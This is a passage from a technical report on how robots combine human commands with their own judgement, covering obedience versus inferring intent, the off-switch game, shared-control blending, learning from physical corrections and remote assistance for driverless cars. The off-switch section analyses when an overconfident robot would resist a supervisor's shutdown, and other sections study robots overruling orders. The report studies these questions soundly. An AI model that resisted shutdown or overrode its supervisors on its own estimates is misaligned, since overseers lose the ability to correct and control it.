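Repetition can also be stronger evidence than the model allows. If the supervisor has watched the robot go left and says "right" again, she has noticed the disagreement and had a chance to reconsider, so a slip of the tongue is much less likely. The model cannot represent this because in it her orders depend only on the current situation and her goal, not on what the robot did after the last order. A designer who wants to give repeated orders more weight has to model how people react when the robot disobeys them.

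### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues tested wrong models in simulation. They drew the weights θ from a normal distribution once per run, and drew new features for every action in the same way at each step. There were 10 actions and 10 features, β was 2, and the robot used maximum likelihood. With the correct model, the robot's advantage was positive and rose to the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders.

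They then changed the number of features in the robot's model. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the supervisor would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but its advantage was still positive and eventually reached the maximum.

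The hospital example helps explain this asymmetry. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot down a longer corridor because patients are asleep along the shorter one, but the robot's model has no feature for noise. The longer corridor is worse according to that model, so her order looks like a mistake. The fewer features a model has, the more orders look like this. With a single feature, only the two actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be optimal, so the robot could never follow an order for any of the other eight. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

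Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had heard only that order would have followed it. With a good model, the answer should almost always be yes. If the share of orders it would have followed is clearly below one, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were. The test depends on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot tends to follow the first order it hears. They know of no equally simple check for a robot with a prior, which may have good reasons to reject a first order.

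### The case for literal obedience

The theorem in favour of inference assumes a correct model of what people want, which no robot has. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" for now. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) accepts that machines should sometimes refuse an explicit command, but points out that machines can be wrong too and that examining every command makes them less efficient.

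Literal obedience also offers predictability and accountability, which the reward in the model leaves out. A supervisor who knows that "right" makes the robot turn right can plan around it and use the command in an emergency. An inferring robot's behavior depends on its prior, its assumed β and every order it has heard, none of which she can see. If a robot that obeys literally delivers medicine to the wrong ward, the log records who sent it there. If an inferring robot makes the same mistake by overruling her, responsibility is divided among her, the designer who chose the prior and perhaps colleagues whose past orders shaped the estimate.

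However, some commands are dangerous to obey, often because the machine has information that the person lacks. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) starts from a guide dog that refuses to step into a crosswalk when this would endanger its handler. The paper models a leader who suggests actions and a follower who may disobey to prevent harm. The reason to disobey is different in Milli and colleagues' model, where the supervisor knows everything relevant but makes random errors. A hospital robot that sees a trolley blocking the corridor can justify stopping without a theory of its supervisor's preferences, because it can safely assume that she doesn't want a collision.

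Refusals of this kind are easier to explain and audit than refusals based on an estimate of what someone really wants. They still require the machine to understand the command. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) credits this point to Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz, and argues that the scope for disobedience should match how much autonomy the machine has been given. A delivery robot could reasonably obey literally by default, refuse when there is evident physical danger, and ask the supervisor when an order is merely surprising. Asking takes a few seconds, while the robot with the prior in the pharmacy example may waste several trips.

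### Commands, ratings and the off switch as choices

The evidential reading also applies to other signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost everything a person does to a robot as a choice from a set of options. To interpret a signal, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of the person's choice then has the same form as before, with the reward of the behaviour in place of the value of the ordered action. (Jeon and colleagues multiply by β where Milli and colleagues divide by it, so their β is high for a reliable person.)

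| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Command for one action | Any available action | Taking that action |
| Instruction in words | Any instruction that fits the task | All the routes consistent with the words |
| Physical correction | Any push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" | "Good" for what the robot did, "bad" for what the person had expected |
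| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |

The rating row fits the dog-training experiment described earlier, in which people judged the same step differently depending on what they had come to expect.

The meaning of an instruction depends on what other instructions the person could have given. If someone tells a robot "do not go into the water", the robot could comply by standing still. But she could have told it to stand still, so her choice of a different instruction is evidence that she wants it to go somewhere. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and language-model agents need it whenever a user makes a request indirectly. The reasoning fails if the designer is wrong about which instructions the person thought were available. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that the robot can open doors will send it the long way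 round, and the robot may wrongly conclude that she wants it to avoid doors.

A robot can treat a shutdown command both as an order to stop and as evidence that what it was about to do was worse than doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used the off-switch game to study when a robot should let a human shut it down. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the answer depends on how uncertain the robot is about the reward and how rational the human is.

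In a simple version of the game, a robot thinks its planned action has a 60% chance of being good, worth +1, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −1. Acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a perfect supervisor decide, she stops it only when the action is bad, which is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 − e. The robot should therefore defer to her as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 90% sure of its action, she would have to be wrong less than 10% of the time. An overconfident robot thus has an incentive to resist a supervisor who is in fact more reliable than it is. (This holds for a robot that reasons about its supervisor, and one that learns by trial and error may respond to being stopped in other ways.)

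With this formalism, a robot can combine signals. For example, it can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, two commands and a shutdown to get a single estimate of the reward, with a separate β for each type of signal. This again assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. The robot can also work out which type of signal to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons between two behaviours became more useful later for fine-tuning.

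The supervisor's choice of signal is also informative. Using the off switch instead of saying "left" suggests that a small change of course would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of signal a meta-choice. They also warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Learning a goal from a push

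Robot arms are a practical test because people can correct them by hand. A conventional arm gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that the push is evidence that the plan was wrong. If someone presses an arm down because it is carrying a mug too high above the table, the arm should keep the mug low after they let go.

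The method works in three steps. The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path)

Finally, the robot plans a new path with the new weights. The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. If the planned path has a total height of 8, the path the person wants has 5, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3 and the next path is lower. The robot repeats the update at every moment of contact and treats each moment as independent evidence, so a long push counts for more than a short one even if the person wants the same thing in both cases.

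Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. In three separate tasks, they pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, close to the table, or away from a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path. With the learning robot, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got a result closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their average score for how well the robot understood them was 5.1 for the learning robot and 1.7 for the other.

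However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated the conventional robot 4.9 and the learning robot 4.7 for how easy it was to anticipate, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant said the robot seemed to fall into another mode when pushed hard enough. The tasks also made inference easier, because the researchers chose the goals and showed them to participants, and the robot had to consider only two features, including the one that needed correcting.

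With more features, a push can teach the robot things the person didn't intend. Someone who presses an arm down to lower a mug may also tilt it slightly, and the robot could infer that she wants the mug tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by having the robot update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct.

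This doesn't help if the feature she cares about isn't in the model. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β together with the goal. If some goal explains the person's pushes well, the robot treats her as reliable and learns from them. If no goal does, the robot infers that she is acting almost at random, and her pushes hardly change its estimate of her goal.

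If a supervisor's orders make no sense under any goal the robot can represent, she may be erratic, or the robot's model may be too poor to explain them. In both cases the robot should be slow to revise its idea of her goal, but it should obey less if she is erratic and more if its model is poor. The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose favors obedience, which is safer when the supervisor is a trained adult who can see what the robot is doing.

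A richer set of possible goals should make such failures rarer. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a person's intent as open-ended Python programs, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and limits on continuous quantities. It learns from demonstrations, but commands could in principle serve as evidence for the same kind of hypothesis. However, Bobu and colleagues note in their own work that the more a set of hypotheses can express, the more easily the robot finds one that roughly fits a push it has misinterpreted. It then needs much more input before the mismatch can be detected.

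A system can also learn from a correction's timing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes that when and where a person intervenes reflects her ongoing assessment of the robot and so gives clues about her goal. If she lets a robot arm carry a mug high over the bare table and pushes the arm only as it nears a laptop, she is probably worried about the laptop, which the direction of the push alone would not show.

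### Commands the robot cannot yet read

All these methods assume that the robot can identify the action a command names, even if it is uncertain whether the supervisor wants that action. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) drops this assumption. Its robot can distinguish gestures and recognize each as an instruction, but it has to learn what each one means while it learns the task.

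The robot learns what a command means with the help of ratings, rewards or both. Suppose the supervisor points to her left at a junction. The robot records that this gesture goes with this junction, tries a corridor and receives a rating. It uses the rating to update its preference for that corridor at this junction, and makes the same update to its preference for that action in response to the gesture. After a few junctions, it has learned that the gesture means "turn left". It can then act correctly at a junction it has never seen, as soon as she points. At each step, the robot follows either what it has learned about the place or what it has learned about the gesture, depending on which favours one action more clearly.

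The robot needs fewer learning steps because it can reuse what it learns in one situation in others. In principle, a robot with 864 states and nine actions has 7,776 state-action combinations to learn. With nine gestures, it has to link each state to a gesture and each gesture to an action, which takes 864 + 81 = 945 steps.

Najar and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which a robot sorts objects and on a maze, using a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Adding instructions to ratings reduced the number of steps it took for 99% of training sessions to succeed from 503 to 103 in the sorting task and from 393 to 39 in the maze. It also reduced the total number of signals the teacher had to give, by 72% and 60% respectively.

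Mistaken instructions reduced the benefit. When 30% were wrong, the robot still learned the maze faster than with ratings alone (253 steps), and in the sorting task it was faster in 97% of sessions. When half were wrong, it needed 1,011 steps for sorting and 1,756 for the maze, so it would have done better without instructions.

A subtler failure appeared when the robot learned the maze from a reward function and the teacher gave commands but no ratings. Many places in the maze have two equally good directions. If the teacher signals "north" where the robot has already found that east works, the robot may learn that the signal means "east" and then go wrong wherever only north will do. When the teacher gave commands in only 30% of places, 74 of the 1,000 sessions never succeeded, whereas every session succeeded without commands. Adding ratings solved the problem and made the commands useful,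 because the teacher could then reject the wrong interpretation.

Najar then taught a real Baxter robot to sort objects, using hand gestures for instructions and nods and head shakes for ratings. Over four sessions in each condition, instructions cut the average training time from 33 minutes to 25 with a simple description of the objects, and from 67 to 31 with a detailed one. He was the only teacher, and he used one gesture for each action. A screen on its head showed him which gesture the robot had recorded for the current situation, so he could correct a wrong entry and didn't have to repeat a right one.

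## Combining a command with the agent's own choice

After a robot identifies the action a command names, it has to combine that command with the action its own policy proposes. Engineers call this shared control, or shared autonomy if the robot also works out the person's goal and helps her reach it. Designs range from robots that carry out every command exactly as given to robots that use the command as one clue when making their own plan. Most designs have a parameter that sets how closely the robot follows commands, so any ranking of designs from most to least deferential is approximate.

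### Full override

In a full override, the machine executes the supervisor's command if there is one and its own proposed action otherwise. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classes this as control switching. Control can also switch from a person to the robot, either because the robot is confident about what she wants or because she is about to steer it into danger.

An override changes the robot's action but not its plan. If the supervisor steers left at a junction with a joystick and then lets go, a robot that still plans to go right will turn around. The designer therefore has to decide when control returns to the robot and whether it should replan first. The supervisor may also return control when the robot is in a position that its policy has rarely encountered.

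Overriding the robot's choice also discards whatever the robot knows. Suppose every junction has two exits and the supervisor names the right one 80% of the time. On its own, the robot is right 60% of the time at half the junctions and 95% of the time at the other half, or 77.5% overall. If she commands at every junction and the robot always obeys, it is right 80% of the time. If it obeyed her at the hard junctions and kept its own choice at the easy ones, it would be right 87.5% of the time, but it would have to know which junctions were easy. If it was overconfident and was really right only 60% of the time everywhere, obeying selectively would make it right 70% of the time, which is worse than always obeying.

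Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, also proposed a partial override called control sharing. With probability β, the agent takes the action that its model of the trainer scores highest, and otherwise it makes its own choice. β shrinks during training to reduce the trainer's influence. They built the method for ratings, but a designer can replace the highest-scored action with a command, and β is then the probability that the agent obeys. At β = 0.7, the agent ignores about three commands in ten at random, however urgent they are. Krening and Feigh found that people become more frustrated when an agent follows advice probabilistically, because it seems to disregard them.

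### Linear blending

When actions are quantities such as speeds or steering angles, a robot can execute a weighted average of the two choices:

a = (1 − α) · a_agent + α · a_human

Dragan and Srinivasa set out this approach in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The weight α is the supervisor's share of control. If she steers 30° left, the robot's own choice is 10° left and α is 0.75, the robot turns 25° left. When α is 1, her command overrides the robot's choice, and when α is 0, her command has no effect. Some papers instead define α as the robot's share.

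Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) reports that linear blending is especially common in assistive wheelchairs and that much of the research on shared control consists of new rules of thumb for setting the weights. The simplest rule keeps the weights constant. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), an operator drives a robot with a joypad while an obstacle-avoidance program computes its own velocity, and each contributes half of the final velocity.

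Other designs tie α to the robot's confidence about the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes one such measure from Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments. The confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which the robot doesn't help. If the robot's share of control equals its confidence and D is 10 metres, the supervisor has 80% of the control when the robot is 8 metres from a ward and 20% when it is 2 metres away.

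This leaves her in charge while the robot's prediction of her destination is very uncertain. However, being close to a target is weak evidence that she wants it. If the robot has wrongly predicted that she is heading for surgery, it pulls hardest towards the surgical ward just as she tries to drive past the door. A designer can instead measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely goals. With two wards at 0.7 and 0.3, the confidence is 0.4 wherever the robot is.

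The robot's own help can distort those probabilities. If it steers towards surgery and then counts that movement as evidence that surgery is the goal, the probability it assigns to its first guess keeps rising. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the probabilities only from what the person does with the controls.

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that the right weight depends not only on distance and goal probabilities but also on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is about its own policy. The paper's method removes the weight α. The robot follows a field of movements that specifies how to proceed from any position. When the operator's commands push it to a new position, it continues from there.

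In a training method called HG-DAgger, a person takes full control when the robot goes wrong. *BlenDAgger* (2026) instead blends the person's action with the robot's predicted one during the intervention, so the robot keeps part of the control, and then trains the robot on the blended actions. Unlike earlier blending systems, it does not assume a list of possible goals. If the robot's share of control falls to zero during interventions, the method is the same as HG-DAgger.

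### When the average is worse than either choice

Suppose an empty bed is in the middle of the corridor. The supervisor steers 20° left to pass it, and the robot proposes 20° right. Either would work, but with α = 0.5 the average is 0°, and the robot drives into the bed. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* warns more generally that a blended action can be worse than following either party.

Tying α to the robot's confidence doesn't solve this, because as confidence rises from 0 to 1, the blended angle swings from 20° left to 20° right and passes through 0°. A collision check can catch the worst cases. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* describes a design in which the robot alters the person's command only if that command would lead to an inevitable collision. This keeps the robot out of the bed, but the designer has to add the check separately because the averaging formula doesn't represent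 the obstacle.

### Multiplying probabilities

A robot can combine its own probabilities for "left" and "right" with a person's, even when the two are separate corridors and cannot be averaged. Griffith and colleagues introduced one way to do this, called policy shaping, in 2013. The agent multiplies the probability its own policy gives each action by the probability that the action is right according to the person, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

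Suppose the robot gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and a supervisor who is correct 80% of the time says "right". The product for right is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the product for left is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After rescaling, right has a probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.

If the robot always takes the most probable action, it obeys her here. With two exits, it overrules her only when it is more than 80% sure of the other one, because it is then more reliable than she is. This rule produces the selective obedience that reached 87.5% in the earlier example, and it fails in the same way if the robot is overconfident. A robot that is 99% sure of left gives right a probability of only 4% after the command. If it starts with a probability of zero for right, it will never go right, however often she orders it. A designer who wants the supervisor's command to always prevail also needs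 an override.

Griffith and colleagues designed the method for ratings. If an agent has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals of an action, and each rating is right with probability C, then the action is right with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, two more approvals than disapprovals give 0.94. A command slots into the same scheme as a probability for each action.

The multiplication is an application of Bayes' rule only if the robot's 0.6 is its belief that left is the best action, not just the rate at which it tries left while exploring. The supervisor's mistakes also have to be independent of the robot's. If both rely on the same out-of-date floor plan, her agreement adds much less information than the formula implies.

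Multiplication also works for steering angles, where it shows when linear blending is justified. Suppose a bell curve with standard deviation σ_agent describes the robot's preferred angle, and another with standard deviation σ_human describes the angle the supervisor probably wants. Their product is a bell curve too, and its peak is exactly the linear blend with

α = σ_agent² / (σ_agent² + σ_human²)

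The combination gives more weight to whichever input has the smaller standard deviation. If the robot proposes steering 10° left with a standard deviation of 5°, and the person steers 20° left with a standard deviation of 10°, then the weight on the person's command, α, is 25/125 = 0.2, and the combined distribution peaks at 12° left.

Trautman objects that linear blending follows from a probabilistic model only under restrictive assumptions, including that the person's and the robot's preferences each have a single peak. The bed in the corridor violates this assumption because the robot's preference has two peaks, one on each side of the bed, with a gap in the middle. His alternative keeps the full distributions and looks for the combination of movements that is jointly most probable for the operator, the robot and the people moving around them. It includes a term for how well the robot's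 path agrees with the operator's.

For example, suppose the robot puts 70% of its probability around 20° right and 30% around 20° left, with a standard deviation of 5° on each side. The supervisor steers 20° left with a standard deviation of 10°. Multiplying the two distributions puts 99.6% of the probability on the left. If her steering is much less precise, with a standard deviation of 40°, 59% lies on the right, and the robot passes the bed on that side. Driving straight ahead remains very improbable in both cases. However, the method requires the designer to supply realistic distributions and the robot to search among their peaks many times a second.

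"Policy shaping" has a second meaning in robotics. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) uses the term for systems in which the person's command is an input to the robot's policy, and only the policy's output reaches the motors. In blending, the person and the robot produce commands in parallel, and the system combines them at the end.

### Choosing a good action close to the command

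Multiplying probabilities ignores how bad a mistake would be. A robot that assigns a 60% probability to going left gives an order to go right the same weight whether the wrong corridor wastes ten seconds or ends at a staircase. To account for that difference, the robot has to compare action values.

Action biasing, another of Knox and Stone's methods, adds a bonus of β · Ĥ(s, a) to each action value when the agent chooses an action. Ĥ is the trainer's predicted score, as in TAMER. With commands, the bonus can be β for the ordered action and zero for the rest. The robot then obeys if the ordered action's value is less than β below the highest value. In the corridor example from the start of the report, left, straight on and right had action values of 8, 4.4 and 0.8, so the robot would obey "straight on" if β was above 3.6 and "right" if β was above 7.2.

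The bonus affects the agent's choice but not its reward, so it does not directly change what the agent learns about the corridors. Krening and Feigh cite Knox and Stone's work as evidence that critique is more efficient when treated as information about the policy than as a reward.

With action biasing, a robot that rejects a command usually takes the action it values most. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy et al., 2018), the agent instead discards every action whose value falls below a threshold and takes the remaining action closest to the person's input. Suppose the supervisor says "right". If the threshold is 0.5, the robot obeys her. If it is 4, the robot goes straight on, because that is the nearest direction with an acceptable value, and if it is 5, the robot goes left. In front of the bed, the robot discards the collision course and keeps her command of 20°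 left.

This method requires a sensible measure of distance between actions. Going straight is the closest action to turning right, but it may lead to a different wing of the hospital. For small adjustments to steering or speed, closeness is a better guide to what the person would accept.

The agent learns its action values by trial and error, using the task reward and treating the person's input as part of what it observes. It doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how people steer. For example, it can learn that a nudge to the left near a pair of doors usually means the person wants to go to maternity. Reddy and colleagues report that the person and the agent together did better than either alone, though they describe the work as a proof of concept. If the learned values are wrong, the agent can discard a good command.

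### Planning for several possible goals

Javdani and colleagues have the robot plan for all the person's possible goals at once, since a robot that guesses one goal before helping is of little use while it is unsure. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the situation, here the person's goal, is hidden from the agent.

Each movement of the controls changes the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, with the person modelled as noisily rational. For every goal, the robot then estimates the cost of each action, including the cost of everything it would still have to do afterwards. It weights these costs by the probabilities of the goals and favours the action with the lowest total:

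Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

The sum is over the goals. b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the robot's position, a is its action and u is the person's input. This Q is a cost, unlike the action values earlier in the report, so lower is better.

Suppose surgery and maternity lie off the same corridor, and the robot doesn't know which ward its supervisor wants. If it drives straight on for now, the whole trip will take 20 seconds to either ward. If it turns left immediately, the trip will take 18 seconds to surgery or 30 to maternity. At even odds, turning left would take 24 seconds on average, so the robot drives straight on without waiting to learn her goal. It turns left once the probability of surgery passes 83%. A blending robot with zero confidence would leave all the driving to her.

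The calculation uses the person's input a second time, in a penalty on disagreement. In the experiments, this penalty was the squared difference between the robot's action and the one she commanded. A heavier penalty would make the robot defer to her more.

An exact solution would take far too long to compute, so the robot acts as if it will learn the goal at the next step. This means it never moves just to find out what she wants, such as by heading for the wrong ward to see whether she objects. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the person is always giving information anyway and would probably find such tests frustrating.

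### Speed and the feeling of control

Javdani and colleagues compared this planner with linear blending in a study of ten people who had experience with robotics. Participants used two joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Half of them started with the planner. Participants finished faster with the planner (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

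Yet participants felt more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (planning), their average preference was 2.9. They also rated blending higher on whether they would like to use it, at 4.9 out of 7 against 4.1 for planning. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study shows planning's gain in speed more clearly than a preference for blending. But participants knew that the planner was faster and still didn't prefer it, and one complained that the planner seemed to have a mind of its own.

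The recordings suggest a reason. Some of those who preferred the planner let it control most of the movement and touched the joysticks only to point it at the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the planner, apparently because it was approaching the object in a way they didn't want. The planner's cost function accounted for little besides distance, so a better one might have reduced the conflict. More practice might have helped too. Each participant had only three recorded grasps with the planner, and some said they were starting to like it by the end. The model also assumed that people steer as though the robot were not helping, which was untrue of those who left most of the movement to it.

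Javdani and colleagues were surprised, because earlier studies had found that people would give up control for speed. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries had preferred more control, but the methods compared had taken about the same time. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* also mentions lower comfort despite better performance, but it cites Javdani and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

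### How long a command lasts

A robot that makes several decisions a second needs a rule for when a command such as "left" stops applying. Newtonian Action Advice, the algorithm behind the advice agent in Krening and Feigh's study, treats a command as a push that "friction" eventually stops. The agent keeps moving in the commanded direction for a set number of steps, then returns to its own policy. The command has full force throughout those steps rather than weakening gradually, as the metaphor might suggest.

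The designer calculates that number by multiplying the desired time between commands, in seconds, by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds and never going below half a second, because people may not notice anything shorter. A robot that takes two steps a second and follows each command for three seconds would follow it for six steps.

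Commands that persist for several steps save the supervisor effort. In Krening and Feigh's rescue game, the shortest route takes five steps down and five to the right. If each command lasts five steps, the person only has to say "down" and "right", whereas single-step commands would require ten instructions. However, a command that lasts too long drives the agent into a wall unless someone corrects it. For a delivery robot, it might be better to end a "left" command when the robot finishes the turn than after a fixed time.

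The agent also stores the command for every place it passes through while obeying it, and repeats the command when it returns there. A newer command for the same place replaces the old one. The agent always follows a stored command, even if its own experience of rewards points to a better action.

Krening and Feigh chose this rule so that people could decide how the agent does the task. An agent that eventually maximises its reward may drop the person's way of doing things, and she may feel ignored. In one simulation, four commands led the agent around the radioactive area in 12 steps for a reward of 100, while the shortest route took 10 steps for a reward of 102. Under this rule, a person who wants the safer route can keep it despite the lower reward. However, a mistaken command also stays in force until she notices and replaces it. With Knox and Stone's shrinking β, the agent can eventually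 stop following its trainer's mistakes, but also her preferences.

Policy shaping was the method behind the critique agent in the human study described earlier. Compared with that agent, the advice agent did as follows:

| Measure | Result for the advice agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Higher | 0.0000003 |
| Training time | Shorter | 0.0008 |
| Steps to finish the game | Fewer | 0.004 |
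| Number of inputs from the person | No significant difference | 0.26 |
| Speed of response, as people judged it | Faster | 0.000002 |
| Clarity of how it used input | Clearer | 0.00001 |
| Intelligence, as people judged it | Higher | 0.0001 |
| Frustration | Lower | 0.005 |
| Performance, as people judged it | Better | 0.035 |

Unlike Javdani and colleagues, Krening and Feigh found no conflict between performance and the feeling of control. Their participants could see the whole game and usually knew the best route, so an agent that obeyed promptly also did well. Javdani and colleagues' participants had to guide a complicated robot arm with two joysticks, and the robot could often do better by departing from their input. People probably have to give up control for speed only in tasks where the machine can improve on their commands.

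### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis and trucks already combine human input with their own choices on public roads. A vehicle that encounters an ambiguous situation can request help from a remote worker. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in the US to find out how this works, and his staff compared their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

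Most of the companies describe the human input as advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to dispatchers who give information to human drivers. The truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes its own safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

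Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a question, an agent may check whether a passenger has left the car, say what is happening in a scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent responds.

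The agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the car can reject or postpone what they suggest. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter it. This resembles Reddy and colleagues' filter because the machine accepts the human's choice only if that choice passes the machine's own test. The agents can also suggest movements that the car did not plan. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent called 911 after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and later gave the car directions to the curb.

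Waymo has one tool that comes closer to a direct command. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. In February 2026, Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training. It may have fewer occasions to use it now, since it paused all its US freeway driving in November 2026 after a ban in California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

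Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can normally give advice, change the car's path or destination, or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they can take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. The car's software checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before granting access. In the terms used earlier, this is a full override with conditions on the handover.

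| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, apart from prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
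| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | At worst 333 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car | Up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost 9 metres at 65 mph, so Tesla's speed limit greatly reduces the risk. A car that checks advice against its current surroundings can cope with a longer delay, provided the advice is still correct when it arrives.

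All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said that requests per mile had fallen over time. It also did not disclose in its letter how often its cars reject advice, so outsiders cannot estimate how often the cars follow it. The letter cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's practices met the industry's guidelines for remote assistance and checked that they did not amount to remote driving.

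Waymo disclosed at a Senate hearing in February that about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office objects that those agents need only a local driving licence. By the end of March, Markey was urging federal safety officials to investigate practices across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

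A car can do something dangerous without anyone ordering it to. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such incident in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. A month earlier, while regulators were examining similar incidents, Waymo had issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

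Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was standing still.

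A more plausible explanation is that the human agent supplied a false fact and the car had no independent way to reject it. A safety check on a suggested path depends on the car's estimate of its surroundings, and the agent's answer changed that estimate. Suppose the car assigned a 60% probability to the signals being active and treated its agents as right 99% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities, as in policy shaping, lowers the 60% to 1.5% after a "no". The car asks for help when its estimate is uncertain, which is also when a single human answer can most easily settle the question.

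Even at 1.5%, the car might have done better to wait. If passing a loading school bus is a thousand times as bad as another half-minute's delay, the expected harm of driving on is 15 times that of waiting.

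## Learning by copying the commanded action

A command makes a machine do the right thing once. To make the effect last, a learning system can store the command together with the situation in which the supervisor gave it, and train its policy to choose the same action in similar situations. Newtonian Action Advice also stores commands, but it repeats each one only in the place where the agent obeyed it. A policy that learns by copying can also act at a junction where it has never received a command, provided the junction looks enough like those where it has.

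### From a command to a training example

Each training example pairs a state s, such as what the robot's camera shows at a junction, with a label, the commanded action a. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to the commanded actions by minimising the average of this loss over all stored pairs:

L = −log π(a | s)

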